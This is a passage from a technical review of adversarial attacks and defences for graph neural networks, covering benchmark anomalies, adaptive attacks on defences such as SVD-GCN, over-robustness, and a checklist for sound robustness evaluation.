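The type of graph can also change how the attacks rank. Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks on the citation graphs. But on Squirrel, where linked pages usually have different labels, Nettack flipped 1.9% of a GCN's predictions with one edge and PR-BCD flipped 69.9%.

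### Zeros that don't mean robustness

On Chameleon, the other graph of this kind, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 0.00% for every attack and budget. Its filter had deleted every edge, because linked pages rarely have similar features. The model then classified each page by that page's features alone, so no change to the edges could affect the classification.

These attack results don't show how much accuracy a defence loses by deleting edges, because the attacks target only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand. If a defence lowers accuracy from 70% to 45%, the nodes it now gets wrong can't become targets, so the attack results don't get worse. Reporting accuracy without an attack, next to that of a plain neural network that ignores the edges, would reveal the loss.

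GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are also suspicious. Its misclassification rate was exactly 35.73% for the baseline, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA at every budget, in both the evasion and the poisoning tests. This rate probably measures something other than robustness to the attacks.

A zero can also mean that the attack did nothing. NoisyGNN, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, had a rate of 0.00% on PubMed under FGA and PGD at every budget, yet one edge chosen by the naive baseline flipped 31% of its predictions. Its average rate for one edge is 16% over all seven attacks and 22.5% without the two zeros.

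### Attacks that don't finish on larger graphs

On ogbn-arxiv, only the baseline, PR-BCD and SGA finished within the 120-hour limit, and only against a GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack took about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one victim, or more than 17 hours for 50 victims, while SGA took about 4 seconds per victim.

With five edges per victim, SGA flipped 58.7% of the GCN's predictions in the evasion test, PR-BCD 39.3% and the naive baseline 36.7%. Geisler and colleagues reported a much higher rate for PR-BCD on this graph, 92%, with only three or four edges for an average node. Much of the difference is probably because the benchmark's sample includes the best-connected nodes and its attacks use a fixed surrogate. Ngo and colleagues also had only one data split for this graph, so their figures are less certain than those for Cora.

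### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the changes with knowledge of the defence. Most papers that propose a defence instead prepare an attack on an ordinary GCN, run the defended model on the changed graph and report how well it performs. This tests whether the defence blocks changes designed for another model.

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and designed adaptive attacks for seven of the most popular. Before the attacks, they tuned each defence, and the ordinary GCN used for comparison, to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tested on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, attacking single nodes and the whole test set, before and after training.

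Jaccard-GCN, which deletes edges between nodes that share few features, was the easiest defence to break. The attacker only has to pick edges that the filter keeps, much as the HAO objective helps injected nodes pass a similarity filter. The first working version of this attack took half an hour to develop.

SVD-GCN took three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation (LRA), which keeps the graph's dominant patterns and removes most of the detail. Edges chosen by Nettack mostly disappear in this step. Gradients don't help directly either, because the calculation of the approximation makes them very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the step with an estimate that has usable gradients:

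$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx \text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W$$

Here δA contains the attacker's edge changes, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of W estimates how much of a changed edge would survive the approximation. It is the average of the scores of the edge's two nodes, where a node's score measures how well the dominant patterns represent it. If a hub has a score of 0.9 and ordinary nodes have 0.1, an edge between the hub and an ordinary node gets a weight of 0.5, and an edge between two ordinary nodes gets 0.1. The attacker can then follow the gradient towards edges that the defence won't remove.

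The resulting attacks added many links to well-connected nodes. With 2% of Cora-ML's edges changed, SVD-GCN's accuracy was already below 24%, far lower than an undefended GCN's. The final test always used the original defence, including the approximation step, so the attack worked on the real model, not just the estimate.

Attacking a single victim doesn't always require such work. Mujkanovic and colleagues also used a greedy brute-force attack that tries each possible edge change near the victim, runs the model on each and keeps the most damaging one. It works on any defence because it needs only the model's outputs. It was usually the strongest attack on single victims, ahead of PGD and Nettack. An outsider who can query a platform often enough could run a similar attack without knowing which defence the platform uses.

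To compare defences over many budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest attack at each budget and measured the area

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

where c(b) is the accuracy that remains after a budget of b, and a_MLP is the accuracy of a plain neural network. The area stops at b₀, where the attacked model is no better than the plain one and a defender might as well discard the graph. They used this measure for attacks on the whole test set, and the ordinary area under the curve for single victims.

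The adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average, which is different from lowering accuracy by 40 points. Suppose a defended model starts at 80% accuracy, the plain network scores 60%, and a fixed attack lowers the defended model's accuracy linearly to 60% by changing 10% of the edges. An adaptive attack that does the same by changing 6% of the edges reduces the area by 40%. With 5% of the edges changed, the defended model's accuracy would be 70% under the fixed attack and 63% under the adaptive one.

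Almost half of the seven defences were less robust than the ordinary GCN under attacks on the whole test set. GRAND and a model with a robust average kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their original papers reported. Graph changes designed to attack one defence often worked on others, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their changed graphs as a quick first test. A defence that fails on any of these graphs isn't robust, but passing on all of them is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test without the graphs designed to attack it.

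The benchmark's 8.4% for GNNGuard in the evasion test is the damage done by attacks designed for other models, and an attacker who targeted GNNGuard could do more. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges is unusually effective against it, which makes sense because the defence concentrates on suspicious links.

Ngo and colleagues tested an adaptive version of PR-BCD on only two other defences, and found little difference from the version with a fixed surrogate. On one of them, RobustGCN, which represents nodes by probability distributions, the adaptive attack with one edge flipped 27.7% of the predictions on Cora, compared with 32.4% for the fixed surrogate. An attacker who knows the model can always reuse the edges from the surrogate, so the lower figure reflects a poor search rather than a lack of useful information.

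The benchmark excludes stronger adaptive attacks on the grounds that real attackers and defenders rarely know each other's methods. This is reasonable for estimating the damage from an uninformed attacker, but it is a weak basis for calling a defence robust, because platforms often keep the same defence for a long time and attackers can learn from its mistakes. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested only changes to edges, mostly on two small graphs, so their results don't show how the seven defences would cope with a hijacked account that rewrites its posts.

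### When the old label is no longer right

All these experiments count a changed prediction as a failure. But if an attacker replaces most of a node's neighbourhood, the node's true label may have changed, and a model that keeps its old prediction may be wrong. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calls this over-robustness and claims to be the first study of the problem on graphs. It uses a reference classifier to decide the correct label after a change, whereas earlier work on images relied on people to relabel the altered pictures.

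Suppose half of a platform's accounts are genuine and half are spam, and each link goes to an account of the same kind with a probability of 0.8. A genuine friend then makes an account four times as likely to be genuine, and a spam friend makes it four times as likely to be spam. If the account's own posts favour "genuine" by 3 to 1, the odds with g genuine friends and s spam friends are

$$3\times 4^{\,g-s}$$

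With three genuine friends, the odds in favour of "genuine" are 192 to 1. Adding three spam friends reduces them to 3 to 1, so "genuine" is still the better answer. With a fourth, they fall to 0.75 to 1, and the best possible classifier would switch to "spam". A model that keeps predicting "genuine" after four or five new spam friends would get a perfect score in a robustness test, even though it would be failing to use good evidence.

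This calculation assumes that the new links arose in the same way as the old ones. If the user chose to befriend four spam accounts, the links are evidence about the user. But if the spam accounts merely started following the user, or an intruder wrote the links into the database, the user hasn't changed and the old label is still right. Most attacks described as fraud or sabotage are of this second kind. The objection is stronger for tests of how a model responds to natural changes in the graph, and for graphs in which a node's links partly define its class.

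Attack results are most doubtful when the budget is large and the victim has few links. In the benchmark, a paper with one real link can end up with five false ones, and Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed changes of up to twice the victim's degree. Some of the errors counted in such cases may be reasonable responses to the new graph. Certificates have the opposite weakness, since a model can score well by ignoring changes that matter. A plain neural network that ignores the links has a perfect guarantee against edge changes, but it would also miss every case in which the links revealed that an account had become a spammer.

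### A checklist for testing an attack through a few nodes

1. Set the budget in attacker nodes, and say how the attacker gets them. State whether the victim can be one of them, how many links each may change, and whether the same nodes serve against every victim or the attacker may choose new ones each time.
2. Restrict features to values that a real node could have. For lists of words, that means whole words and a limit on their number. For embeddings, write the text first and compute the embedding from it.
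3. Draw a large random sample of victims and break the results down by degree and margin. If the sample includes extra hubs, weight the groups by their share of the graph before giving an overall rate.
4. Say whether each victim gets a fresh copy of the graph or all victims share one.
5. Tune the victim model on clean validation data, repeat the test over several splits, and report its accuracy without an attack next to that of a plain neural network. Check how many edges the defence deletes.
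6. Run the same budget with random attacker nodes and with the best-connected nodes that the rules allow. For attacks on edges, include a simple method that links victims to hubs.
7. Attack the defended model directly, and also try changes prepared on other models. Report the most damaging result at each budget. If the platform retrains its model on data that outsiders can edit, retrain it in the test as well.
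8. For larger budgets, ask people or a reference classifier whether the old label still fits. Count predictions that change too early separately from those that fail to change when they should.
9. Compute a certificate for the same model and the same kind of attacker, and report the number of attacker nodes it covers next to the number that the best attack needs.
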